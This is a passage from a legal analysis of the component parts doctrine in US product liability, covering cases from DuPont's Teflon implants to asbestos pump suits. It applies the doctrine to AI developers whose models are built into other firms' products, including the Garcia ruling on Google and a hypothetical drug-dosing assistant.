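When DuPont learned in 1967 that Homsy wanted Teflon for medical use, it wrote to the hospital that it did not make its products for that purpose. It mentioned published reports that pure Teflon implants wore badly and tended to disintegrate in load-bearing joints. The hospital signed a disclaimer, and Homsy replied that his own research had solved the problem. DuPont sold him the material. In 1977 it also made him sign a statement that buyers who used its plastics in medicine had to rely on their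 own judgment and accept full responsibility.

Federal regulators authorised the implants in 1983. By the end of the decade the film was breaking into particles inside patients' jaws, wearing away the bone and causing pain. Regulators ordered the implants off the market in 1991. Vitek went bankrupt, and the patients sued DuPont. About 280 of their cases reached the Eighth Circuit together.

The patients accepted that Teflon film has many safe industrial uses but argued that it was defective for the use DuPont could foresee. The majority replied that the defect lay in Vitek's decision to use the film in a jaw. Changing the film's design would have made it a different material, and DuPont had no control over how Vitek designed, tested or made the implants. For the same reasons, DuPont owed the patients no warning, whether they sued in strict liability or negligence.

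One judge dissented, arguing that the usual reasons for protecting suppliers did not apply to DuPont. DuPont did not need to research its customers' products, because it already knew Vitek was using the film in implants. There was also evidence, including testimony from a chemist who had worked at DuPont for more than thirty years, that the company knew Teflon would fragment under load however Vitek designed the implant. The judge would have let a jury decide whether DuPont should have stopped selling to Vitek or adequately warned it of the known risks.

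The dissent has the stronger argument about cost, since DuPont needed no expert to discover a danger it had described in its own letter. But DuPont had warned the customer in writing, and the customer was a specialist who said it had a solution. It is hard to say what more DuPont should have done, short of refusing the sale.

DuPont eventually told Vitek, in November 1989, that it would fill no more orders because of concern about lawsuits. Although DuPont won those lawsuits, it had to defend hundreds of claims over implants that had each earned it a few cents. An insurer's guide, Medmarc's *Component Parts and Raw Materials Successors and Distributor Liability*, notes that cases with several defendants become especially costly when some of the companies have gone out of business, as Vitek had.

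Other companies also stopped supplying materials for implants, and Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. Congress found that courts had very rarely held such suppliers liable, but that they were leaving the market anyway, partly because of the cost of litigation. The Act lets a supplier of raw materials or parts for medical implants have a claim dismissed before the parties exchange most of their evidence. The supplier loses this protection if it made or sold the implant itself, or if its materials did not meet the specifications in its contract. A court can also bring a negligent supplier back into the case after a judgment, for example when the patient is unlikely to collect the full damages from the other defendants. The Act does not cover claims about silicone gel breast implants.

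The Act largely kept the substance of the doctrine but made its protection cheaper for suppliers to use. Congress evidently thought a shortage of materials would harm patients who needed pacemakers and artificial joints more than a narrower right to sue would harm injured patients.

### Harm from the intended use

Gill Tellez-Cordova, a lamp maker, cut and sanded metal with power tools and developed a serious lung disease. He sued the tools' manufacturers. They replied that the dust he breathed came from the metal and from abrasive discs made by other companies, and that their tools were merely components.

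In *Tellez-Cordova v. Campbell-Hausfeld/Scott Fetzger Co* (2004), the California Court of Appeal let a suit against the makers of grinding tools go ahead. According to the complaint, the tools worked only with abrasive discs, the discs were harmless until the tools spun them, and the tools' sole purpose was to grind metal. The manufacturers therefore didn't need a range of experts, only knowledge of what happened when people used their tools as intended. There was also no maker of a finished product between the manufacturers and the injured man.

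In an earlier California case, a grinder's maker could be liable for harm from foreseeable misuse after a disc exploded. The judges drew on that case to ask how a manufacturer that must warn about misuse could be exempt from liability for harm from the intended use.

The manufacturers argued that their tools had many uses and could grind wood, plastic or glass. That might have mattered at trial, but they had asked the court to dismiss the suit before hearing any evidence, so the judges had to accept the complaint's allegation that the tools had only one purpose.

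Flavio Ramos developed lung disease after working for more than thirty years in foundries that made metal parts. He blamed fumes from molten metal and dust from the plaster, sand, limestone and marble used in the moulds. These materials have many uses, and their suppliers argued that the component parts doctrine protected them from liability. An appeals court had accepted that argument four years earlier in a very similar case involving the same kind of lung disease.

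In *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc.* (2016), the California Supreme Court unanimously refused to apply the component parts doctrine. It held that the doctrine applies when the component or raw material is not itself defective, the manufacturing process changes it into part of a different finished product, and a defect in that finished product injures its user. No finished product had hurt Ramos, who said the raw materials had injured him directly while he was using them as the suppliers intended.

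The ruling did not make the suppliers liable. Ramos still had to prove that their materials had a design defect or lacked adequate warnings, and the suppliers could still argue that they had relied on his employer to warn him. *Ramos* restates the doctrine's scope more than it creates a new exception, because the doctrine protects suppliers only from liability for harm caused by somebody else's product.

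### Dangerous parts that somebody else adds

Asbestos litigation has tested the related question of whether a company is liable when it sells a non-defective machine and the buyer adds a dangerous part. By the 2000s many asbestos makers had gone bankrupt, so sailors who fell ill sued companies that had supplied the US Navy with pumps and valves.

Patrick O'Neil served on the aircraft carrier *Oriskany* from 1965 to 1967, supervising repairs in the engine and boiler rooms. He died about forty years later of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Crane had supplied valves for the ship and Warren had supplied pumps at least twenty years before he came aboard. Some of the valves and pumps had originally contained asbestos seals, but the Navy had long since replaced those seals with ones made by other companies. Other companies had also made the insulation around the machinery.

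In *O'Neil*, the California Supreme Court rejected the family's claims and held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combination. The court cited *Tellez-Cordova* as an example of the first exception and *DeLeon* as an example of the second. The power tools in *Tellez-Cordova* had thrown harmful dust into the air, whereas nothing about the pumps or valves in *O'Neil* released asbestos. Foreseeability "standing alone" was not enough for strict liability or negligence. Otherwise, the court said, a company that makes matches would have to warn people about dynamite.

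The court also reasoned that Crane and Warren had no influence over the safety of the Navy's other purchases and earned nothing from them. It added that if every manufacturer had to warn about everything customers might use with its product, there would be so many warnings that users would probably ignore them all.

The court relied heavily on its finding that the valves and pumps did not need asbestos to work, although the Navy's specifications required it. In a footnote, the judges accepted that the family would have had a stronger argument if the machines could not run without a defective part, but they left that question open. Goldberg Segalla's *California Appellate Court Reverses Dismissal of Two Cases*, a law firm's commentary, describes later suits over equipment used with asbestos brake linings. An appeals court revived those suits under the *Tellez-Cordova* exception, which it said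 required a "special relationship" between the manufacturer's product and the harm.

In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court took up the question that *O'Neil* had left open. Kenneth McAfee and John DeVries, both Navy veterans, developed cancer after working on ships with pumps, blowers and turbines that required asbestos to function as intended. The manufacturers often delivered the equipment as bare metal, and the Navy added the asbestos. The case fell under maritime law, which federal judges develop much as state judges develop the common law.

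Lower courts had taken three approaches. Some held a manufacturer liable whenever it could foresee that a buyer would use its product with a dangerous part. Others never held it liable for a part it had not made, sold or installed. Six of the nine justices chose a middle rule, written by Justice Brett Kavanaugh. A manufacturer must warn when:

1. its product requires the incorporation of a part;
2. it knows, or has grounds to know, that adding the part will probably make the whole dangerous when people use it as intended;
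3. it has no reason to believe that the product's users will realise the danger.

A product "requires" a part if the manufacturer tells the buyer to add it, if the manufacturer built the product with a similar part that will need replacing, or if the product would be useless without it. Kavanaugh agreed with the manufacturers that a test of foreseeability alone would burden them too heavily. But he saw little difference between a company that knows its machine needs asbestos and one that sells a machine with the asbestos inside. He added that the machine's manufacturer may understand the combined danger better than the asbestos manufacturer, whose product might be used almost anywhere.

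Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, agreed with the majority that foreseeability alone was the wrong test, but would have held the manufacturers responsible only for their own products. He argued that the asbestos makers could warn users at the lowest cost, and that extending the duty to other manufacturers would weaken the asbestos makers' incentive to warn. The majority and dissenting opinions both cite Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* to support their opposing conclusions.

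Gorsuch also expected many disputes over the new test. He questioned whether a part is "required" if a substitute exists but costs more, and whether the integrated product is the turbine or the entire ship. If the rule spread beyond maritime law, he warned, makers of hot dog buns might have to warn about processed meat and makers of flashlights about leaking batteries. The bun is a poor example because people can eat it with something else. The flashlight is a better one because it needs batteries to work, though a court might find the danger too well known to need a warning.

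Gorsuch suspected that the majority was looking for someone able to pay, since the asbestos makers were bankrupt and the Navy was probably immune. The majority acknowledged that maritime law has a special concern for sailors, and it declined to set a rule for cases on land. State courts can follow either opinion.

### The facts that decided the cases

Fischer observes that decisions about component suppliers "often appear confused and contradictory". They look more consistent when grouped by what the supplier did and how the injury happened.

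| Case | Component | Supplier's role | Possible uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Childress* (1989) | Hydraulic valve | Adapted it to the buyer's requirements | Many kinds of machine | Supplier won |
| *Zaza* (1996) | Steel tank | Built it to the buyer's plans | One coffee plant | Supplier won |
| *TMJ Implants* (1996) | Teflon film | Sold a standard material, with warnings to the buyer | Very many | Supplier won |
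| *DeLeon* (1983) | Shaker bin | Designed it for the exact site | One factory | Jury to decide |
| *Tellez-Cordova* (2004) | Grinding and cutting tools | Designed them for use with abrasive discs | One, according to the complaint | Suit could proceed |
| *Ramos* (2016) | Metals, sand, plaster and stone | Supplied them for use in the foundry | Many | Suit could proceed |
| *O'Neil* (2012) | Pumps and valves | Met Navy specifications | Did not need asbestos | Suppliers won |
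| *DeVries* (2019) | Pumps, blowers and turbines | Often delivered them without asbestos | Needed asbestos to work as intended | Lower court to reconsider |

The number of possible uses explains less about who wins than judges' language suggests. The tank in *Zaza* had only one use and its maker won, while the sand and limestone in *Ramos* had many and their suppliers lost the argument. A single use counts against a supplier mainly when the supplier chose that use, as the power tools' makers did. The tank's maker had only bid on someone else's drawings.

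Liability depends largely on who controlled the dangerous choice. Vitek chose Teflon, and Maxwell House left out the safety devices. In *DeLeon*, by contrast, the bin's maker helped create the dangerous layout by designing the bin for the site. A supplier that recommends its component for a purpose takes on more responsibility. The Tennessee judges cited a case in which a lumber supplier was not liable for collapsed bleachers because it did not know what the buyer was building and had not recommended the inferior wood.

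It also matters whether the component caused harm simply by working as its supplier intended. It did in *Tellez-Cordova* and, on the worker's account, in *Ramos*, whereas Teflon film on a frying pan or a pipe harmed nobody.

It is unclear how much the supplier's knowledge matters. Knowing the end use did not make Gresen liable, and knowing about a specific danger did not make DuPont liable. In *DeVries* knowledge was essential to the duty to warn, but only because the equipment could not function as intended without a dangerous part. Under most of these rulings, a plaintiff who can prove only that the supplier knew of the use or the danger is in a weak position, though the dissents in the Teflon and coffee-plant cases show that judges disagree on this point.

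*Childress*, *Zaza*, the Teflon decision and *O'Neil* ended the claims against the suppliers. *DeLeon*, *Tellez-Cordova*, *Ramos* and *DeVries* only allowed claims to continue, without deciding that a supplier had to pay.

### The dosing assistant

If the court treats the model as a component, the developer will compare the integrator to Maxwell House, which left out a safeguard that the plans required. The integrator chose to use the model for drug doses and removed the review message, and the developer would not be liable merely because it could foresee this. The patient would do better to argue that the component was itself defective. The tank in *Zaza* had no flaw of its own, but a model that misplaces decimal points in several products may have one. If that flaw produced the tenfold dose, the doctrine would not protect the developer, even if it had little or no part in designing the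 assistant. If the error came from the integrator's training on hospital notes, the patient would have to show that the developer substantially participated in the integration. Providing a technical service is not enough by itself.

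## When a general-purpose model is the component

*Garcia* appears to be the only case in which a US court has applied the component parts doctrine to the technology behind an AI model. Judge Conway addressed the doctrine in about two pages of a 49-page order, before either side had produced evidence. Lawyers will still cite the order because there is little other authority.

### Google's part in the Garcia case

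Character Technologies had its own language model and did not rent a finished one from Google, so Garcia's theory about Google was based on where the model came from. By her account, as set out in an order of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They started work on their own company before leaving that November. In May 2023 Google began supplying the start-up with cloud computing in return for a convertible note, a debt that can turn into shares. In August 2024, about five months after Sewell Setzer's death, Google licensed the start-up's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

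Google argued that Garcia had identified no proprietary Google part inside the app, and no substantial participation by Google in integrating one.

Conway agreed with Google that it had not supplied a component if Garcia meant only that the start-up had used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. Conway cited *Levine v. Wyeth* (2010), in which a federal court refused to treat drug companies as component suppliers just because a generic manufacturer had copied their label.

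But Garcia had also alleged that the start-up's model "was invented and initially built at Google", and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design. Conway accepted this as an allegation that Google supplied a component. On substantial participation, she relied on Garcia's allegations that the start-up needed Google's cloud infrastructure to build and maintain its products, and that the app "wouldn't be a product" without Google's specialised chips. Conway called this a "considerable level of involvement". The defect that allegedly resulted from the integration was the model's human-like manner, which led Setzer to read too much into its words.

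She contrasted *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), in which the defendant had worked with Saturn to design car seats for its 1995 models. The court found that this collaboration alone was not substantial participation, noting that most components are designed to work inside a finished product.

The contrast doesn't help Garcia as much as Conway suggested. A company that designs seats with a car maker has at least influenced the car, whereas a company that supplies computers doesn't decide how a chatbot talks. The app's need for those computers doesn't show that their supplier helped design it, since the app needed electricity too. Other courts have described participation more narrowly. Porter Wright's *Ohio Court of Appeals reaffirms component parts doctrine* covers *Zager v. Johnson Controls* (2014), another case against a car-seat maker. Under the Ohio rule, the supplier of a sound component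 is liable only if it builds or assembles the finished product or substantially participates in its design. Garcia's claim that Google's technology went into the design of the app would fit that rule much better than her claim about chips.

None of this established what Google did, because Conway had to take Garcia's allegations as true. Garcia alleged that Google had built the original model on "information and belief", meaning that she believed it but did not claim to know it first-hand. Some summaries omit such qualifications. *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) reports that Google "substantially participated" in the integration, but Conway found only that the allegations supported that theory.

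Google denied it throughout. Two months before the ruling, Insurance Journal quoted Google spokesman José Castañeda as saying that the company "has never had a role in designing or managing" the start-up's model or technologies. After the ruling, he said that Google had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it" (Payne, *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, Associated Press). Nobody tested either account at trial. Google joined the settlement of January 2026, and *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the court filings contained no admission of liability.

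On his blog, Eric Goldman fears that Conway's reasoning could make any company strictly liable if it lets others integrate its language model. He argues that developers might then stop offering their models to other firms, leaving even fewer companies in control of the industry. The order is narrower than that, since Conway refused to base liability on public technology and required that a company both contribute a component and be involved in integrating it. But if supplying computing power counts as involvement, almost every developer that runs its model for customers on its own machines is involved, and Goldman's worry is fair.

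### Aiding and abetting

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies. Under the rule Conway applied, someone who gives substantial help to another's wrongdoing can share liability for it only if they actually know about the wrong. Neither carelessness nor providing routine business services is enough.

Google argued that a person cannot aid a strict liability tort, because strict liability doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge. Conway disagreed. The maker of a defective product may be liable without knowing about the defect, but a plaintiff can still prove that a helper knew about it.

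On knowledge, Conway pointed to allegations that Google's staff had studied the dangers of its conversational models and warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". On substantial help, she relied on how far Google had fitted its cloud services to the customer. She distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided the Islamic State by letting it post as anyone else could. Google's services, by contrast, were available only to sophisticated customers and "were catered to fit" the start-up's needs.

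A developer that tailors a model for a hospital supplier might therefore have trouble calling its help routine. The knowledge requirement should protect most developers, though. The weakest part of this finding is the step from knowing in 2021 that LaMDA had risks to knowing in 2023 that another company's app was defective. Goldman points out that Conway could not consider what Google or the start-up had done in the meantime to fix the problem. On a full record, a plaintiff would probably need evidence that the developer knew about the particular product, such as injury reports it received while still serving the customer.

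### Other suits

Few other plaintiffs have sued a company over a model inside someone else's product. The state attorneys general whose suits Bernard and Hendrix describe are suing OpenAI over its own product, ChatGPT. So are the parents of a woman with epilepsy, in a case that closely resembles the dosing example. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medicine, and that this medicine was keeping her alive. OpenAI supplied both the model and the app, so it has no integrator to blame.

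In November 2026, a suit against Google over its Gemini model reached a federal court in California. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that a North Carolina couple blame Gemini, which their daughter used on a school-issued laptop, for a dangerous obsession she developed at 13. The school was a deployer of Gemini rather than an integrator. If it only passed on what Google had built, the component parts doctrine would not apply.

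A suit filed in December 2025 could show whether reviewing a model's safety makes a business partner responsible for harm the model causes. Suzanne Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft after her son killed her and then died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reports that the estate accuses Microsoft of approving the 2024 release of GPT-4o "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated". According to Insurance Journal, OpenAI's published document on the model's testing credits Microsoft's Bing and safety teams "for their partnership on safe deployment". That credit is weak evidence by itself, and a company should not become liable for a whole product because it helped with safety checks. Approving a release knowing that testing was incomplete would be more serious, if the estate can prove it.

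Microsoft is not a defendant in *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, a separate federal suit over what appear to be the same deaths. The plaintiff's law firm, Hagens Berman, lists OpenAI's motion to dismiss as denied "in full or in part", without specifying which claims survived. Moen searched and found no such ruling as of 25 October 2026, so the ruling may be more recent.

Plaintiffs also have a practical reason to pursue suppliers. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports that Character Technologies is looking for a buyer under court supervision. Had Garcia won a large award from the start-up alone, she might have struggled to collect it. *The Buck Stops Here*, a Florida Bar Journal article from the mid-2000s, concludes that the risk of a bankrupt defendant is no reason to abandon the doctrine, since most product suits carry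 it. That is a fair answer for a supplier that did nothing wrong, but it doesn't settle whether a given supplier did.

### Can a model be defective in itself?

Under section 5 of the 1998 Restatement, a supplier is liable for harm from a component that is itself defective, even if the supplier had little to do with the finished product. The Tennessee Supreme Court used the earlier case of *Kellar v. Inductotherm* (1978) to show where the defect must be. A foundry worker fell into an open pit that his employer had left around a furnace. The furnace's maker knew about the installation plans but had not drawn them up. It was not liable, because the defect had to be in the "self-contained component part", and nobody claimed that the furnace failed to heat and store metal properly.

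A furnace's function is easy to state, but a general-purpose model's function covers every use its developer markets it for. If the developer sells it for conversation, research and arithmetic, failures at those tasks are failures of the model, not just of the app built on it.

The clearest candidate for a defect is a fault that appears wherever people use the model. For example, models sometimes invent facts, and the same weakness can produce a fake court case in a legal brief or a fake side effect in a medical summary. Unfitness for one particular use is less clearly a defect. A model that misreads one hospital's private abbreviations may be sound for everybody else, and an integrator that relies on it there has made the same kind of choice that Vitek made when it used Teflon in jaw implants.

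A general-purpose model differs from a contaminated raw material in how often the defect appears. Arsenic in coffee beans reaches everyone who drinks the coffee, whereas a model may invent a fact in one answer out of thousands. To prove a design defect under the Restatement, a plaintiff needs more than the bad answer. The plaintiff must also show a reasonable alternative design, perhaps an earlier version or a competitor's model that made the mistake much less often, or a safeguard that would have caught it. The developer will reply that all models invent some facts, and that changes which reduce these errors may make the model slower or more likely to refuse. That argument is strong against a claim that the model should never err, but weak if the developer had a better version and didn't use it.

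Encouragement of self-harm is a grave fault, but it can occur only in products that let people talk to the model, and not, for example, in a program that sorts invoices. If a component had to be dangerous in every possible use to be defective, this fault would not qualify, which seems wrong. *The Buck Stops Here* repeats a list by Fischer of the situations in which courts have held component suppliers liable, including when a component has several uses and is dangerous in most of them. That is more flexible, but counting uses makes little sense for a model with thousands. A better test would be whether the model is reasonably safe in the kinds of use for which the developer offers it. Most developers offer their models for conversation, so this test would cover encouragement of self-harm.

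In *Garcia*, Conway treated the model's human-like manner as a problem that arose when the company put the model into the app, and she did not decide whether the model itself was defective. Her approach seems right, because a character that stutters and insists it is real may be harmless in a game for adults but dangerous when a lonely 14-year-old believes it.

A plaintiff who claims the model was defective will need an expert to testify to that. In *Bostrom Seating v. Crane Carrier* (2004), a man was hurt when his garbage truck rolled over, and the truck's maker sought reimbursement from the seat's maker. The injured man's own expert had testified repeatedly that the seat was not defective, and the Texas Supreme Court ruled for the seat's maker. An expert on AI would have to examine the model itself as well as the finished product, for example by giving the model the same requests outside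 the integrator's software.

### What counts as substantial participation

If the model itself is sound, the injured person has to show that the developer took a substantial part in integrating it. The law firm Hodgson Russ contrasts companies that sell off-the-shelf parts with companies that help design the customer's product, and AI developers do many things in between. Except for the last row, the table ranks these activities by how strongly the older cases suggest that they count as substantial participation. Courts have not ruled on most of them, so the final column is a prediction.

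| What the developer does | Closest authority | Likely weight |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes an interface or the model's weights | The chain in *Crossfield*; LaMDA's public technology in *Garcia* | None by itself |
| Provides standard documentation and support | Restatement commentary on technical advice | None by itself |
| Lets customers fine-tune without its help | The tank built to the buyer's plans in *Zaza* | Little |
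| Reviews a customer's design | The furnace maker in *Kellar*, which knew the plans | Little, unless it also changes the design |
| Sends engineers to work with the customer | *Bearint* | Depends on what they design |
| Helps to choose the model for the job | Restatement commentary on choosing a component | Considerable |
| Fine-tunes a model jointly for one product | The shaker bin designed for its site in *DeLeon* | Strong |
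| Keeps control over updates and filters | No close older case | Unsettled |

A developer that reviews and approves a customer's plans knows more than the furnace maker did, because it has considered the risks. Under the older cases, however, knowledge alone rarely makes a supplier liable. The position changes if the developer tells the customer to drop a confirmation screen or to let the model act without approval, because it has then helped to design the product.

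The same distinction helps classify the work of engineers on loan. If they fix errors in how the customer's software calls the interface, they are providing the kind of technical service that the Restatement's commentary excuses. If they write the system prompt for a dosing tool or decide which answers a nurse will see, they are working on the product itself. *Bearint* is the best precedent for the developer, because designing a part together with the customer was not enough for liability there. But it may fit system prompts less well, because a system prompt shapes nearly everything a chatbot does, while a seat is a separate object inside a car.

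A developer whose sales staff recommend a small, cheap model for calculating drug doses has helped to choose the component, even if none of its engineers saw the finished software.

The case for holding the developer liable is strongest when it fine-tunes the model jointly with the customer, because it is then designing a component specifically for one product at the customer's invitation. The main obstacle is *Childress*, where the court excused a valve maker that had adapted its valve to a log splitter, partly because the valve was a recognised component with other uses. A model that the developer's staff tuned on one customer's medical notes for that customer's product is much less like a standard part.

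Continuing control is the activity with no real precedent. The makers of the valve and the tank could not alter them after delivery, but a developer that runs its own model can alter it every week. Suppose an integrator designs its product and tests it thoroughly, and the developer then updates the model, which begins to round doses differently. The developer has changed how the finished product behaves. A court might call this participation, and Conway's reliance on what Google supplied for "maintaining" the app supports that reading. A court could equally find that section 5 is about the design of the product, and that an update sent to every customer is just continued supply. If so, control would matter more in negligence. Conway noted that under Florida law a defendant owes a duty to guard against a risk only if it is in a position to control that risk, and a developer that can shut off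 its model is usually in that position.

Sayidali, in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, suggests that developers should build safety features into their models or require certain tests and content filters before a customer may launch a consumer product. She also warns that exclusive partnerships and joint design could make a developer liable as a component maker, and gives OpenAI's long partnership with Microsoft as an example of deep involvement. Given these rankings, a cautious lawyer might advise developers not to ask customers about their products. Courts can avoid that result by treating general safety conditions as terms of sale, and counting only decisions about a particular product as participation in its design. Sayidali goes too far when she says that suppliers should ensure the safety of the system their component goes into, because section 5 exists largely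 to spare suppliers that task when they had no part in the design.

### Is a model like a raw material?

Developers have a good argument for being treated like component suppliers. Like Teflon or steel chain, a general-purpose model goes into products that its maker neither chose nor understands. A developer that had to check every product would need to employ doctors, bankers and driving engineers, a burden the courts refused to impose in *Crossfield*. The developer may also earn only a small fee for each request, while the integrator sells the finished product for far more. If the fee doesn't cover the risk, the developer may stop offering the model to hospitals, as some companies stopped selling materials to implant makers.

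The comparison with DuPont is weakest on what happens after the sale. DuPont could not inspect or repair the Teflon in a patient's jaw, but a developer that serves its model through an interface can correct a fault for all its customers at once. The majority in the Teflon case also thought that a redesigned film would be a different material, whereas developers regularly change their models and sell them for the same purposes. Publishers of open-weight models, however, are nearly in DuPont's position once other people have the files.

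Control should not be overstated. The developer might spot a flood of questions about drug doses without knowing whether a pharmacist checks every answer.

In cases such as *Childress* and *Zaza*, the courts also assumed that the buyer understood the dangers better than the supplier. With AI, the integrator knows more about hospitals, but the developer knows more about the model, and neither may know how the model will behave in a hospital. David Warnick, an Illinois lawyer, writes in the Chambers guide that if Illinois passed bills now before its legislature, a manufacturer that embeds another firm's language model would inherit liability for a component "it did not build and may not fully understand". He notes that Illinois also holds component suppliers strictly liable when their part makes the finished product unreasonably dangerous, and he advises manufacturers to agree in writing with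 their model suppliers on who bears the risk. Such an agreement divides liability between the two companies but does not bind the patient.

*The Buck Stops Here* supports the doctrine but suggests a limit that suits this situation. It accepts that a supplier may lose the doctrine's protection if it has inherently superior knowledge of the risks of a particular integrated use, or if the manufacturer is clearly ignorant of them. The Teflon majority did not adopt that limit, but DuPont had warned a specialist who claimed to have solved the problem. A developer that knows its model misplaces decimal points, and sells it to a medical software firm that doesn't know, has a much weaker excuse.

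The developer also looks more like the maker of what the user received when the integrator adds little to the model. In *Ramos*, the California Supreme Court confined the doctrine to components that become part of a different finished product. A hospital system with its own drug database, safety checks and screens is a different product from the model inside it. An app that passes the user's question to the model and displays the reply under a new logo is hardly a different product.

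### The dosing assistant

The developer ran an interface and let the integrator fine-tune the model through it. Its staff did not choose the hospital notes or design the screens, so it probably did not take a substantial part in the integration. The patient's better claim is still that the model was defective in itself, since the developer offers it for tasks that involve numbers. The patient would need an expert to identify a practicable change that would have made the decimal-point errors rarer. The developer's continuing control over the model helps the patient, because after the first reports the developer could have made that change for every customer without a recall.

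## Warnings, terms of use and knowledgeable buyers

A developer that took no part in designing the finished product must still warn about the dangers of its own model, because a component sold without an adequate warning counts as defective. But the developer seldom has contact with the nurse or driver who relies on the model's answer. It deals with the integrator, so disputes are usually about whether warning the integrator was enough.

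Plaintiffs may well choose to bring warning claims. *Who is responsible when AI causes harm?*, a guide from the Canadian law firm Torys, suggests that people injured by AI medical devices may prefer these claims because a design flaw in a complex algorithm can be hard to identify. It is easier to show a jury that a warning was missing.

### Leaving the warning to the buyer

The basic rule, still known as section 388, dates from the first Restatement of Torts, published in 1934, according to Hanson Bridgett. In the second Restatement's version, a supplier is liable if it has reason to know that a thing is likely to be dangerous in use, has no reason to think users will realise this, and fails to take reasonable care to inform them. Under the official commentary, warning the buyer is enough only if it gives reasonable assurance that the information will reach the people whose safety depends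 on it.

In *Persons v. Salomon North America* (1990), a California appeal court held that a ski-binding maker could rely on a rental shop to warn skiers. The maker knew that its binding might not release properly with certain untreated plastic boots. It told the shop about the problem and explained how to recognise and treat those boots, but did not warn individual skiers. A skier whose bindings failed to release in a fall sued the maker and lost. The maker had no effective way to reach people who rented skis for a day, and the shop had its own legal duty to warn them.

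The fullest modern statement of the law on knowledgeable buyers is in the Supreme Court of California's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016). William Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver, handled dusty cement pipe in the 1970s and developed mesothelioma more than thirty years later. Johns-Manville had made the pipe, which carried no warning and contained traces of crocidolite, the most toxic kind of asbestos. Special Electric had brokered sales of crocidolite to Johns-Manville. A jury put 18 per cent of the fault on Special Electric and 49 per cent on Johns-Manville, but the trial judge threw out the verdict against Special Electric, which had argued that it did not need to warn a buyer as expert as Johns-Manville.

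The state's highest court reinstated the verdict and set out what it calls the sophisticated intermediary doctrine. To use this defence, a supplier must prove that it gave its buyer an adequate warning, or knew that the buyer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger. It must also prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people who would encounter the product. The defence applies to both strict liability and negligence claims.

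Special Electric had trouble with both requirements. Johns-Manville was the country's largest maker of asbestos products and had known since the 1930s that asbestos was harmful, but no evidence showed that it knew how much more harmful crocidolite was than other kinds. At least one Special Electric salesman had told customers that crocidolite was safer. There was also no sign that Special Electric had ever relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone, and a former employee testified that Johns-Manville had failed to warn its own workers before the mid-1970s.

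Two justices agreed with the result but thought the rule too lenient. Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye objected that a supplier could escape liability by assuming that its buyer ought to know of a danger, and that the buyer could then assume the same about the next company in the chain. She argued that putting a warning in the sales contract costs almost nothing, so a supplier should have to give one unless it knows that the buyer already understands the danger. Her argument is even stronger for a developer that serves its model through an interface, since it can reach every customer through an account and an e-mail address.

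In *California Adopts the Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine* (2016), Morrison Foerster expects the ruling to extend to many kinds of component supplier but calls it "hardly a free pass". Other states use similar tests. According to the American Law Institute, Utah's highest court has adopted the same standard of reasonableness in a case about a boat passenger.

### Doctors and prescription drugs

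A related rule, the learned intermediary doctrine, gives drug companies firmer protection. When a doctor prescribes a drug or medical device, the manufacturer generally has to warn the doctor, not the patient, because the doctor knows the patient, chooses the treatment and can explain the risk. California adopted the doctrine long before *Webb*.

A warning does not always protect a manufacturer from liability. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), a patient died after taking an antibiotic that could destroy the bone marrow. The manufacturer had printed warnings of this risk, but it had also promoted the drug so vigorously that doctors might disregard them. The Supreme Court of California let the verdict against the company stand.

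AI developers would like to benefit from the learned intermediary rule, which generally lets drug companies warn doctors instead of patients. But an integrator is not much like a doctor. It has never met the patient, has no professional duty to put the patient's interests first, and earns money from selling the product, which the warning might make less attractive. The doctor or nurse who uses the finished product is a closer match, but the rule depends on that person exercising independent judgment. It would be odd to extend it to software designed so that people don't have to.

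### Policies as warnings

Developers give integrators model documentation, terms of service and usage policies. The clearest instruction to pass on a warning is in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. Under these terms, the integrator must judge whether the model's answers suit its purpose, including where a person should review them, and must notify its users that factual statements may be false, incomplete or misleading and need independent checking. The notification requirement would help Anthropic with the second part of the *Webb* test because it is written evidence that the company relied on its customers to warn people.

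The first part is harder to satisfy, because the warning is so general. Every integrator knows that language models make mistakes, much as Johns-Manville knew that asbestos was harmful. But an integrator may not know that one model misplaces decimal points, or does so more often when a request mixes units. An adequate warning would describe the error, how often it occurs and in what conditions, and tell the integrator to check every figure independently. Torys similarly advises companies to identify the inputs that may affect a device's performance.

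Usage policies are more specific about the dangers, but they mostly give rules without reasons. Anthropic requires professional review of medication doses and a clear statement to the patient that AI produced the recommendation. If the model controls equipment that delivers a drug, the equipment or a separate controller must enforce the dose limits. Any careful integrator would learn from these rules that a wrong dose is possible, but not how likely one is or what kind of error to look for.

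The terms also leave gaps that a hurried integrator could use. The review rule does not apply where the model only applies a fixed formula and makes no judgment about the individual. An integrator might believe this exempts calculating a dose from body weight, although a decimal error is just as dangerous there. The requirements depend on the date as well. Anthropic's 2025 update limited the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing uses and excluded dealings between businesses, which may have left out a tool sold to hospitals. The current policy has no such limit. It took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms.

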